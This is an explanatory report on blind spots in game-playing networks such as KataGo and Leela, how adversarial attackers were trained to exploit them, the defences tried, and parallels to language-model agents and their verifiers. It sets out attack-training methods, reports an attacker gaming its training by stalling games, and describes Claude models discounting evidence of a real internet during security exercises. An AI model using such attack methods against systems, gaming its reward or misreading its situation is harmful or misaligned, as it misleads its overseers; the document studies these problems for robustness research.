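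For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, recorded the network's activity, and inserted it into the network's calculation for the original board, one square at a time. The square where the player would move on the third ply had an unusually large effect. Replacing its activity in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among unrelated squares, the largest effect averaged only 0.55.

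A small add-on network, or probe, trained on the network's activity also identified the destination of the third ply 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of look-ahead up to the seventh ply, although the probe's accuracy there was low. The results depended strongly on the type of position. Cruz also found that disrupting the squares in one promising line often made the network choose an alternative line.

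In principle, an alarm could compare the moves a probe finds with the moves the search predicts. But Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solved, so the probe's 92% accuracy doesn't show how well this would work when Leela is wrong.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the analysis on the forgotten puzzles. The probe was still 79% accurate, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, and disrupting the future moves still affected the output. The network therefore often represented the winning line but did not play it. It usually played a quiet move instead of a forcing one, and 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice.

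To test whether a learned preference for safe play was responsible, the researchers changed the activity in one layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

Disagreement between layers would be a poor warning sign on its own, because many disagreements must be the final layers correcting weaker moves. A policy taken from the second-to-last layer had a rating of 1,670 in the researchers' tournament, against 2,268 for the full network. In the middle layers, the ranking of moves had almost no relation to the final ranking.

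### How many alarms are right

A detector with good detection and false-alarm rates can still be wrong most of the time if misjudgments are rare. Suppose a program misjudges 1 position in 1,000. The detector catches 90% of those positions and raises a false alarm in 2% of the others. Out of 100,000 positions:

| | Misjudged | Judged correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
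| Alarms | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms are right, or about 4%. An agent that makes 150 moves in a game would get about three false alarms. For half of its alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.09%.

Requiring two detectors to agree would help if their errors were independent. With two detectors of the same quality, 67% of the joint alarms would be correct, but they would catch only 81% of the misjudgments. Detectors that rely on the same network are unlikely to have independent errors. If the value network rates a ring as safe, the estimate can stay steady, the search can agree with the network, and the policy can fail to favor a defensive move.

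The share of correct alarms also depends on the opponent. If an attacker steers the game so that the program misjudges 1 position in 10, 83% of the same single detector's alarms would be correct. But an attacker who can train against the detector may learn to reach misjudged positions that it fails to flag, which would bring the detection rate below 90%.

### What to do after an alarm

Because so many alarms are false, it makes sense to start with a response that adds little computation overall, such as searching longer. In the example, using ten times the usual computation on every position that raises an alarm would increase the total by only about 19%. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that makes this kind of decision during the search. It runs the scoring network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the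 scores vary. It then divides the remaining computation between rescoring the same steps and exploring new ones.

Sandmann and colleagues report that longer search recovers forgotten puzzles. But in the hardest ring positions, KataGo chose a losing move even after a billion visits. An agent therefore also needs a way to respond to warning signs that more search doesn't resolve.

The agent could check its judgment against an evaluator that makes different errors, such as a hand-coded module for ladders or fortresses, or a network trained on different data. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page includes a network fine-tuned for 9-by-9 boards, partly on positions that the main networks had badly misjudged. According to the page, this network will have lost the ability to evaluate other board sizes, so an agent has to choose a second evaluator that suits the position.

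An agent that is far ahead can give up a few points to play safe. In the game that Pelrine analysed, one defensive move would have saved the ring without endangering KataGo's lead. If each unnecessary defensive move lost five points, three false alarms would reduce an 80-point lead to 65. But the alarm would have to indicate which group needed defending.

A general penalty for uncertainty may not change the agent's choice, because subtracting β standard deviations from each move's value leaves the ranking the same when all the moves are equally uncertain. The worst-case MCTS that Dam and colleagues developed guards against a wrong simulator, but in Go the rules are exact, and the error is in the value network.

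The agent could also hand the decision to a person. In the example, that person would have to review about 23 alarms for each real misjudgment and recognise the misjudgment when they saw it. A near-beginner might have recognised the one in the game that Pelrine analysed. Recognising the drawing move in the fortress that Stockfish misjudged could take a much stronger player. Showing the reviewer Stockfish's estimate of over 99% would make the error harder to spot.

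## Can attacks find the remaining blind spots, and can training remove them?

Most of the checks so far work only if someone knows what kind of position to test, but an attacker can be trained against the program without that knowledge. Wang and colleagues gave their attacker no information about rings, and it still found a weakness that years of public use had not exposed. A developer could use the same method to find a program's blind spots before an opponent does, and then train the program on them. Tseng and colleagues tested two defences of this kind and a third that changed the type of network, but new attackers beat all three.

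### How an attacker trains against one program

The method requires a copy of the program under attack, called the victim. The attacker can run the victim's network on any position and read its outputs, but can't inspect its weights, which stay fixed throughout.

Training resembles KataGo's self-play, except that the attacker plays against the victim, which Wang and colleagues call victim-play. The attacker learns only from its own moves, because it is meant to exploit the victim, not imitate it. Its network starts with random weights, which encourages it to look for weaknesses instead of becoming a slightly better Go player. When Tseng and colleagues started an attacker from a copy of KataGo instead, its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps.

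The attacker also needs a different tree search. Ordinary MCTS predicts the opponent's replies with its own network, which would make an attacker undervalue its best traps. Suppose a trap wins unless the victim finds one particular reply, and the victim's policy network gives that reply a 2% chance. A search that assumes the best reply values the trap at 0, but a search that samples replies from the victim's network values it at 0.98. Wang and colleagues' adversarial MCTS picks the attacker's moves by the usual selection rule but samples the victim's moves from the victim's policy network.

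Running the victim's full search for every predicted reply is more exact, but it multiplies the compute needed by the victim's number of visits. Against KataGo with 8 visits, the passing attacker won 15% of games when it predicted replies without the full search and 88% when it predicted them with it.

An attacker that starts as a random network would lose every game to a strong opponent, so it follows a curriculum. It first plays an early version of KataGo, then moves on to a later version, or to one that searches more, whenever its win rate passes a threshold. It can also learn from games it loses, because its network is trained to predict details such as who owns each point at the end.

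Wang and colleagues also measured the computing power used to train each attacker, because a high win rate alone wouldn't prove that the attacker had found a blind spot. Anyone with enough computing power could train a stronger player. The passing attacker took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics chip), or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. The ring attacker took just under 14%. Tseng and colleagues, who estimate KataGo's total compute to be higher, put the ring attacker's share at 10%, or 2,223 GPU-days, which is about six years of work for one chip.

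The ring attack appeared only after the researchers had blocked the passing trick and trained again. Once an attacker can win by exploiting one weakness, further training does little to uncover another, so a single run tends to expose only one.

### Training on hand-made rings

The first defence was the ring training that Wu had begun in December 2022. Wu added more positions as online players found them, and the share of self-play games that started from such positions grew from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent. Wang and colleagues' retrained attacker still won 47% of games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits.

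Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 version, which had received more than twice as much of this training. A ring attacker that was retrained again won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It nearly always built the same shape inside the ring. The researchers suspect that the defence had removed many of the other options.

They also trained an attacker from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned about rings, hoping it would find something else. It won 91% of games at 512 visits with a new trick, the gift attack. (They consider this version of KataGo superhuman from 64 visits.)

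In the gift attack, KataGo has one stone inside the attacker's territory and adds a second for no good reason. The attacker captures both with a single stone. KataGo would normally recapture that stone at once, but that would recreate the board as it stood before the gift, which the positional superko rule forbids. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the attacker uses the extra move to make a second eye, which brings a dead group back to life.

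*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the research team's website, describes one game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless. A gift at move 344 revived an entire group, and another at move 366, on the other side of the board, turned the game in the attacker's favor. The attacker won by 10.5 points.

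A reader of *Beyond the Board*, a post about these results, suspected a horizon effect. Wu replied that the disaster is only two or three moves away and that neither the policy nor the value network detects it. His explanation is that the superko rule hardly ever matters, and that the same shape is common in real games, where it is harmless because the stones arrived in a different order. When he switched the superko rule in the network's input, its predictions for these positions did not change. They should have changed, because the true results differ under the two rules, so this is a consistency check in reverse. The error fits a scoring failure, and more search corrects it more easily than it corrects rings because the disaster is so few moves away.

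The attacker also exploited a weakness in its own training setup. It learned to prolong games with long ko fights until they reached the move limit, when the software scored the unfinished board. The researchers began counting these games as losses, which cut the share of games that reached the limit from 59% to 22%. The stalling stopped after they penalized it more heavily than any ordinary loss.

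In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then spent 293 GPU-days retraining an earlier ring attacker against the May version. The retrained attacker won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536 by building larger rings.

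The new attacker also won 35% of its games against the December version at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the previous attacker. So the weakness to larger rings was probably already there, and the previous attacker had converged on a narrower weakness.

Pelrine learned these attacks too. On his third attempt with the larger ring, he beat the December version at 4,096 visits. The narrower ring attack took him more than 20 attempts at lower settings. The gift attack worked for him only when KataGo played with a single visit. At 256 and 512 visits he could set up the position, but KataGo did not offer the stones.

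### Nine rounds of attack and defence

In each round of the second defence, the victim trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and then a new attacker trained against the improved victim. To preserve its general skill, the victim played 82% of its games against itself and 18% against the attacker.

After nine rounds, the victim beat every attacker it had trained against, winning about 97% of its training games against the last one. But the researchers then trained a ninth attacker that the victim had never faced. This attacker won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

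All nine attackers used rings. Some built large groups inside the ring and some small ones, two built groups containing kos, and the ninth made a small diamond. Tseng and colleagues say that a human who can beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all. The defence is to capture the group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. KataGo's networks, however, had to learn each variation largely from examples of that variation.

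Wu argues that there are too many variations for this to work. In his comment he lists questions that affect the fight:

- Does the ring have a big eye, a small one or none?
- Is the eye of the unusual kind that only rings can have?
- Are the ring's connections solid or loose?
- Is the group inside dead, unsettled or alive?
- Is the ring racing to capture another group, making eyes, or both?
- Does the fight involve a ko?
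- Do some liberties take extra moves to fill?
- Is there another ring inside the ring?

Treating these answers as independent gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 864 combinations. If three groups can each have any of five liberty counts, the total rises to 108,000. Some of these combinations are impossible and many are easy, but the count also omits the ring's size and location. Ordinary Go fights are just as varied, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn from.

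The researchers also trained two attackers that had no access to the intermediate victims. The first led KataGo to build a large ring that included "bamboo joints", pairs of KataGo's stones that an opponent normally can't separate. When the attacker threatened to split one, KataGo connected the stones, which let the attacker capture the whole ring. This attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits. The second, which won 91% at 512 visits, began the game by passing several times. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page from the team, describes a game in which it placed its first stone on move 9. At 4,096 visits, the first attacker won only 4% of games and the second only 5%.

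The defence also weakened ordinary play. The original KataGo, which had no protection against rings, won 66% of its games against the final victim when both used 4,096 visits, a difference of about 115 Elo points. Go itself doesn't require this trade-off, because perfect play would be both strong and safe. But a network of fixed size with limited training may still have to give up some ordinary skill.

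### A network without convolution

The third defence was the transformer program, which Tseng and colleagues built to test whether convolution causes the weakness. They trained its network, a vision transformer that divides the board into small patches, from scratch by self-play.

They estimate that it reaches the level of top humans at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals, although *Adversarial policies in Go* notes that one win came in a rematch where the professional had agreed to avoid a particular pattern. A retrained ring attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, close to its 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

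The result refutes the claim that only convolutional networks have this weakness, but the 78% doesn't establish that transformers are at least as vulnerable as convolutional networks. The transformer trained for 563 GPU-days, about a fortieth of the original KataGo's total, and the researchers don't rule out that a much deeper one would avoid the problem.

Before this experiment, Wu commented on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that he was more than 70% confident the main cause was convolution combined with a shortage of examples. He thought notable cases came up only once every few years in top professional play, so a simple method of counting liberties would work more than 99.9% of the time. The transformer result weakens the convolution part of his explanation but not the part about scarce examples. Convolution could still make the problem worse, as the hybrid network's better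 results on rings suggest.

A network of any design could learn a rule of thumb and apply it where it fails. In an interview for Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives the example of a rule for eyes. An eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it, but rings can be an exception.

### What attacks and defences cost

The table gives Tseng and colleagues' main results. An attacker's compute includes everything it inherited from earlier attackers.

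| Victim | Attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute relative to victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
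| Victim after nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Victim after nine rounds | Bamboo joints | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. Without a defence, it lost 72% of games even at 10 million visits, whereas the defended May 2024 version lost 56% with less than a hundredth of that search. The total compute used to train the ring attackers also rose, from 2,223 GPU-days for the original to 3,671 for the larger ring and 7,337 for the ninth attacker. But an attacker can start from earlier work. Retraining for the larger ring took 293 GPU-days, only 0.7% of the compute that KataGo's developers and volunteers had used by then.

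Stopping any one attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, the victim's training took 282 GPU-days and the attackers' took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues still conclude that the attacker has the advantage. A defender preparing for attacks in advance also has to spend compute finding them, and has to find nearly all of them because an attacker needs only one that works.

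They also compared the victim's results against each attacker with its results against a copy of itself. When the victim searches more and the copy's search stays fixed, the victim soon starts beating the copy. It needed a larger increase in search to reach the same win rate against the strongest attackers. Extra search therefore helped less against an attacker that a novice could beat than against a superhuman player.

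### Why a failed attack proves little

A program's exploitability depends on the best possible opponent, and any attacker that someone has trained gives only a lower bound on it:

highest win rate any opponent could achieve ≥ win rate of this attacker

An attacker's win rate is a lower bound on how exploitable the program is, so winning 97% of games reveals a serious weakness, but winning none doesn't show that the program is safe. The gift attacker's 200 straight losses to the May 2024 version show, with 95% confidence, that it would win less than about 1.5% of such games in the long run. A different attacker could still do better, and the larger-ring attack won most of its games against the same version.

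The nine-round experiment provides a clearer example. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did badly once their victims used 16 visits or more, so those victims appeared to be the safest. The ninth attacker then beat all of those victims, even at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues think that the three weaker attackers got stuck refining the first strategy that worked a little.

An attack can also stall for a long time and then succeed. The original ring attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The bamboo-joint attacker's progress levelled off, and it couldn't win at 8,192 visits. The ninth attacker won 42% of games at eight times as many visits, so someone who had run only the bamboo-joint attack might have wrongly concluded that the victim was safe with enough search.

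Small choices in the set-up also affect how well an attack trains. In the fourth round, the attacker made almost no progress when its curriculum began with the victim at 64 visits. Starting at 4 visits worked better, and the researchers estimate that they would have saved 420 GPU-days by doing this first.

An attacker's failure against an older program is equally weak evidence that the program lacks the blind spot. The gift attack worked poorly on earlier KataGo networks, but when Wu examined those networks directly, he found that they also misjudged the gift positions. The attacker had only learned to reach those positions against one particular opponent.

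### Other ways to remove blind spots

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's overview page, describes the small amount of compute needed to stop a fixed attack as the most hopeful result. Training on enough varied attacks might also protect against attacks that were not included. The main obstacle is the compute needed to find those varied attacks. One proposal, latent adversarial training, disturbs the network's internal activity instead of searching for a real game that would cause the same disturbance. This takes less compute, but some of the disturbances may not correspond to any position that can occur.

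Attackers also need to differ from one another. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for many different situations in which an agent plays badly, without training an attacker. Like the genetic search for contradictory chess evaluations, it could expose several weaknesses in one run. But because it looks for bad situations directly, someone would still have to check whether an opponent could steer a game into them.

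Population methods build the attackers into ordinary training. One of them, PSRO, keeps a growing collection of players and trains each new player to beat a mixture of the existing ones. A player that wins only by building rings would join the collection, and later players would have to counter it. The nine-round defence already did some of this, because games against earlier attackers stayed in the victim's training data. PSRO would therefore have to produce many more kinds of opponent to do much better.

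Other methods aim for a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Such methods have beaten professional poker players, and a related one, DeepNash, plays the board game Stratego, whose game tree is 10^175 times larger than Go's. Aiming for an equilibrium may not fix KataGo's weakness, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, idealised forms of self-play also converge to one. A real program's safety depends on how close it gets to the equilibrium in positions it rarely reaches, and nobody has shown that these methods do better on rings.

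A defender could also keep updating the program while opponents are learning to beat it. Each round of repair took between 8 and 85 GPU-days, while the attack took at least 238, so the defender might keep up. But the first attacks would still succeed, and an update can't protect copies already downloaded. KataGo's release notes from October 2025 describe an experimental feature that re-evaluates an earlier position within a single analysis after the program has solved a tactic. This would help with a ring only after the search had found the capture.

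Recent results outside Go follow a similar pattern. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the robustness of defended agents collapsed when the attackers retrained and their numbers changed. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents wrote attacks and defences for robot software over eight generations. Some defences adapted successfully, but attacks continued to break others. In the walking-robot experiment, the attackers began to target the new defence in generations five and six. The experiment was run only once for each of the two robots.

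Training an attacker and a defender together can still make attacks succeed much less often. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) did this with language models, then tested the defender with established methods for provoking harmful answers. One method's success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. Another's, which doesn't have to produce readable text, fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. The defence therefore also worked against attacks from outside its training, but less well against those that needn't be readable, which the training had not focused on.

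### Where KataGo stands in 2026

In the undated Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong, but he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved". He expects that a large enough ring, with the right combination of surrounding groups, can still fool the network, and says nobody knows how to make networks reliable on such positions.

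The last network Tseng and colleagues attacked was the strongest of its size in May 2024. That month, KataGo's developers released the first of a series of larger networks, which the researchers did not attack because doing so would have required extra engineering work. KataGo's training page lists a network of the larger size as the strongest in March 2026, which a contributor trained mostly on KataGo's public data with a new optimizer. The page's ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, which don't try to build rings, so the ratings are little evidence of how well a network handles them.

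The release notes for KataGo version 1.16.5, from May 2026, list experimental support for training transformers but no change aimed at rings. Transformer networks followed in the summer. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that they give significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed and misread complicated fights less often. There appears to be no published attack on these networks. Tseng and colleagues' much weaker transformer gives reason to expect that a retrained attacker would still find rings that the new networks misjudge, but how often it would win is unknown.

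## Do language-model agents fail in the same way?

Language-model agents fail only partly in the same way. An inaccurate score can mislead agents that score several options and act on the highest-scoring one, much as it misled KataGo. But KataGo's estimates were good in ordinary games and failed on rare positions, whereas the coding agents tested in 2026 were badly overconfident on ordinary tasks.

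### How the parts correspond

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) describes mathematical reasoning as a search tree. A position is the problem plus the reasoning written so far, and a move is the next step of reasoning. The true value of a position is 1 if some continuation reaches the correct answer by valid steps, and 0 otherwise. The language model proposes steps, like a policy network. A process reward model, which scores unfinished solutions, takes the place of the value network.

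| Game program | Language-model agent | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | Reasoning steps or actions such as editing a file | Nobody can list them all, so the agent samples a few |
| Exact rules | Websites, files and other software | The agent can't compute an action's result in advance |
| Value network | A verifier, such as a reward model, unit tests or another language model | The verifier may judge only finished work |
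| Estimated chance of winning | The verifier's score, or a probability the agent states | A stated probability need not affect what the agent does |
| Result of the game | A correct answer, a passed test or a later event | The result may arrive years later or never |

Each new step requires the model to write text, which takes far more computation than making a move on a board (Joo and Klabjan, 2026, *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*). These searches therefore compare dozens of options, while KataGo makes thousands of visits. If the model writes the right step once in 10,000 attempts, 64 samples have a 0.6% chance of including it.

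Results also vary more than in a game. In *RE-Searcher*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2025) changed single words in agents' web queries, for example by substituting a synonym, and the new results often differed sharply from the old ones.

Another difference is that a mathematics problem has no opponent. In minimax, the opponent's turns partly offset the optimizer's curse. A search for a proof takes the highest score at every step, so it should overrate its choice more than minimax does. This is an inference from how the two searches work, and none of the studies below measured the difference.

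Many language-model agents write one action, read the result and write the next, without building a search tree. Such an agent has no scores for the plans it rejected, so nobody can compare its first estimate with what a search found later.

### More search with an unreliable verifier

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared guided search with plain sampling, in which the model writes complete solutions independently. The guided search generated eight continuations of each partial solution it had kept, then kept the ones a verifier scored highest. The paper tested two verifiers, one of which predicted whether a partial solution would end in a correct answer, which is close to what a value network does.

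The table shows how many percentage points guided search gained or lost relative to plain sampling in their tests with that verifier and the model DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, a set of competition problems. A problem counts as solved if at least one finished solution was correct.

| Difficulty | 1 finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
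| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, with no level-5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

To find the cause, the researchers completed each partial solution 16 times and checked whether any completion was correct. In 80% of the failures on MATH, the search had produced a partial solution that could still succeed, but the verifier ranked it too low to keep. These were scoring failures in the sense used for the robots, although this test differs from the known-solution probe.

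This comparison favours plain sampling in one respect, because having at least one correct solution helps only if someone can tell which one it is. An agent that used the same verifier to choose would lose part of the advantage. The table also shows only that plain sampling improved faster than guided search, not that guided search got worse as it grew. Yu and colleagues found better evidence of harm in a second test, where they kept the number of finished solutions fixed and gave the verifier more candidates to choose from at each step. Success did not improve, and in some settings it fell.

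Cinquin and colleagues tested a different 7B model, with its own process reward model, on 23 sets of mathematics problems and counted only the submitted answer. When the model wrote eight complete solutions and submitted the one with the best final score, it was right 72.7% of the time. MCTS reached 71.2% and another tree search 71.9%. Neither result was significantly different, although both methods generated far more text. At least one of the eight complete solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so in about 7% of cases the reward model scored a wrong solution highest when a correct one was available.

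The verifier's scores were also less informative earlier in a solution. Their correlation with correctness was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. KataGo's network likewise misjudged rings until shortly before the capture. But some of this difference in correlation would occur even with a perfect verifier, because more of the outcome is undecided at an early step.

### Why rare good steps get lost

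Joo and Klabjan treat the verifier's score as the true value plus a bias and random noise with standard deviation σ. A simple case of their argument shows why hard problems are affected most. Suppose one candidate step can still lead to the right answer, m others can't, and the good step would outscore each of them by 2σ if there were no noise.

Half the time, noise lowers the good step's score. The chance that noise raises a given bad step by more than 2σ is 0.02275. If both happen, the search picks a bad step, so the chance of that is at least

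½ × (1 − 0.97725^m)

With seven bad steps this is 7%, and with 63 it is 38%. If the number of good steps grows in proportion, they also benefit from lucky noise, and more candidates help in this model. Adding candidates hurts when good steps stay rare, which fits the pattern in Yu and colleagues' table.

Joo and Klabjan's remedy keeps several high-scoring steps that differ from one another, so one overrated step can't crowd out the rest. It improved guided search by 17–35% on average and beat the alternatives in 14 of 16 settings. The derivation assumes errors are independent, and Joo and Klabjan treat errors shared by similar steps separately.

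### When extra attempts stop helping

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that makes N attempts and submits a random one from those the verifier accepts. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct attempt and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then

chance of submitting a correct answer = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p)

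With p = 0.1, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, ten attempts include a correct one 65% of the time, but the system submits a correct answer only 43% of the time. More attempts cannot raise the rate of correct submissions above a/s, which is 50%.

In this formula, extra attempts stop helping but do no harm. They can do harm when the system submits the highest-scoring attempt, because success then depends on how reliable the highest scores are. If convincing wrong answers get the top scores, more attempts make the system more likely to submit one.

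When Llama-3-8B-Instruct made thousands of attempts at each MATH problem, at least one attempt was correct for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only about 43%.

Iyengar also examined records of a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues. With one attempt per issue, the agent resolved 32.5%. Discarding attempts that a language-model verifier scored below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct work and the agent had nothing else to submit. A strict filter helped only when there were more attempts to choose from.

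A verifier that works for one model may also fail for a stronger one. On a set of short programming tasks, 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B passed the basic tests, compared with 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scores, repeated scoring and separate criteria improve the choice among long agent runs. The scores can still be close together. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined such scores for 180 runs on 36 computer tasks, where each task had both successful and failed runs. The median gap was 0.049, and for 14 tasks it was below 0.02. A verifier can still rank the right run first when the gap is small, but a little noise could change the ranking.

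An agent can also revise one piece of work repeatedly using a verifier's feedback. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026), this feedback improved a research agent's accuracy by more than 8%, and accuracy peaked in the fourth round. The paper attributes the early peak partly to the verifier's own mistakes.

### How well agents predict their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model would complete a task. The 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes about four files on average. Each model gave one estimate before the work began, when it had read the code but not run it, and another after the work was finished, when it could inspect the change but not the test results.

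| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The estimates made afterwards were only slightly better than guessing, which would give an AUROC of 0.5. The estimates made beforehand look a little better for all three models, but with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Stronger models have since replaced all three, so the gaps may now be a different size.

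The low AUROC is a bigger problem than the high average confidence. Anyone who knows the average gap can correct for it, and for GPT-5.2-Codex a standard recalibration cut the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But this recalibration keeps the tasks in the same order of confidence, so it can't reveal which ones failed. An agent that answered "35%" every time would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its answers would be no use for deciding which work to check.

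A falling estimate didn't predict failure either. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% three quarters of the way through, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Its AUROC at the three-quarter point was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

In a game program, most alarms are false because failures are rare. Failure was common in this experiment, so that problem hardly arises, but detection is still difficult because the signal is so weak.

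Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, rather than judge whether the work was correct, made the estimates less overconfident. In one task, the agent had added a line so that a library catalogue would fetch an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer gave this change, which failed, an 85% chance of being right. The bug-finding reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave the change a 25% chance.

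With the new prompt, the share of failed tasks that got an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45% across all three models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt lowered estimates equally for successes and failures, so the estimates became no better at distinguishing them. For the other two models, it lowered estimates more for failures, but neither difference was statistically significant.

### Replanning at every step

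An agent that reconsiders its plan after each action might notice errors that it would miss if it followed a fixed plan. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions that an agent answers by looking things up in databases or Wikipedia. One version of the agent chose a single lookup at a time, while the other wrote a complete plan and revised it only when a lookup failed. A database lookup counted as failed if it returned no valid result.

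They compared the two versions with four models on five sets of questions. In 17 of the 20 comparisons, accuracy differed by less than 4 percentage points. In the other three, step-by-step planning was more accurate once, by 9.8 points, and less accurate twice, by 15.4 and 17.2 points. It typically used two to three times as much text.

Longer chains of dependent lookups lowered accuracy for both versions of the agent, and planning step by step rarely reduced the drop. When planning step by step, the agent also sometimes repeated the identical lookup after it failed. With Gemini 3 Flash, this happened in 45.5% of one set of questions, compared with 5.9% when the agent planned ahead. Writing out the whole remaining plan may lead the model to try a different approach.

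So replanning at each step brought no consistent gain on these tasks. It may still have caught errors, because time lost to repetition in some runs could have offset the benefit of catching errors in others. Otani and colleagues also expect step-by-step planning to do better when an agent has to explore unfamiliar surroundings.

Neither version added a separate evaluator. If the model accepts a plausible but wrong result, the full-plan version doesn't revise its plan, and the step-by-step version reviews the result with the same model that accepted it. The game cases give reason to expect such errors to persist. In game 4, AlphaGo ran a new search after every move and still needed eight plies to detect the problem.

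Training an agent to check each result may help more. Fu and colleagues' agent writes down what each web query should find, then judges whether the results provide it. A second language model checks those judgments during training. The larger of the agent's two versions answered 44.9% of questions correctly on average, against 43.1% for the best alternative, but Fu and colleagues also changed other parts of the training.

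### Discounting evidence that the surroundings were real

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The incidents took place during exercises in which Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

For most of a long run, the model Claude Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of output the model had received, without the rest of the run, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In its written reasoning during the run, the model had clearly made that judgment only three times, for about 1% of its actions. It treated 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and left the question open for the other 27%.

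An internal research model of similar ability spent part of its run testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was a simulation. It judged 31% of the evidence from that part of the run to be real, compared with 66% when separate copies judged each piece alone. When Anthropic replayed that part, the model reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays.

Some of this gap is reasonable. The separate copies saw the outputs without the instructions, and a good simulation would look real. Suppose a model starts with a 99% probability that it is in a simulation, then sees something ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The probability should fall only to 91%. After three independent pieces of evidence that strong, it should fall to 9%. A model that explains each piece away and returns to 99% never makes that correction.

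The calculation fails if one hypothesis explains all the evidence at once. The research model settled on such a hypothesis, a complete replica of the internet. Anthropic still considers the model's interpretation biased, because most of the evidence the model had gathered supported the opposite conclusion.

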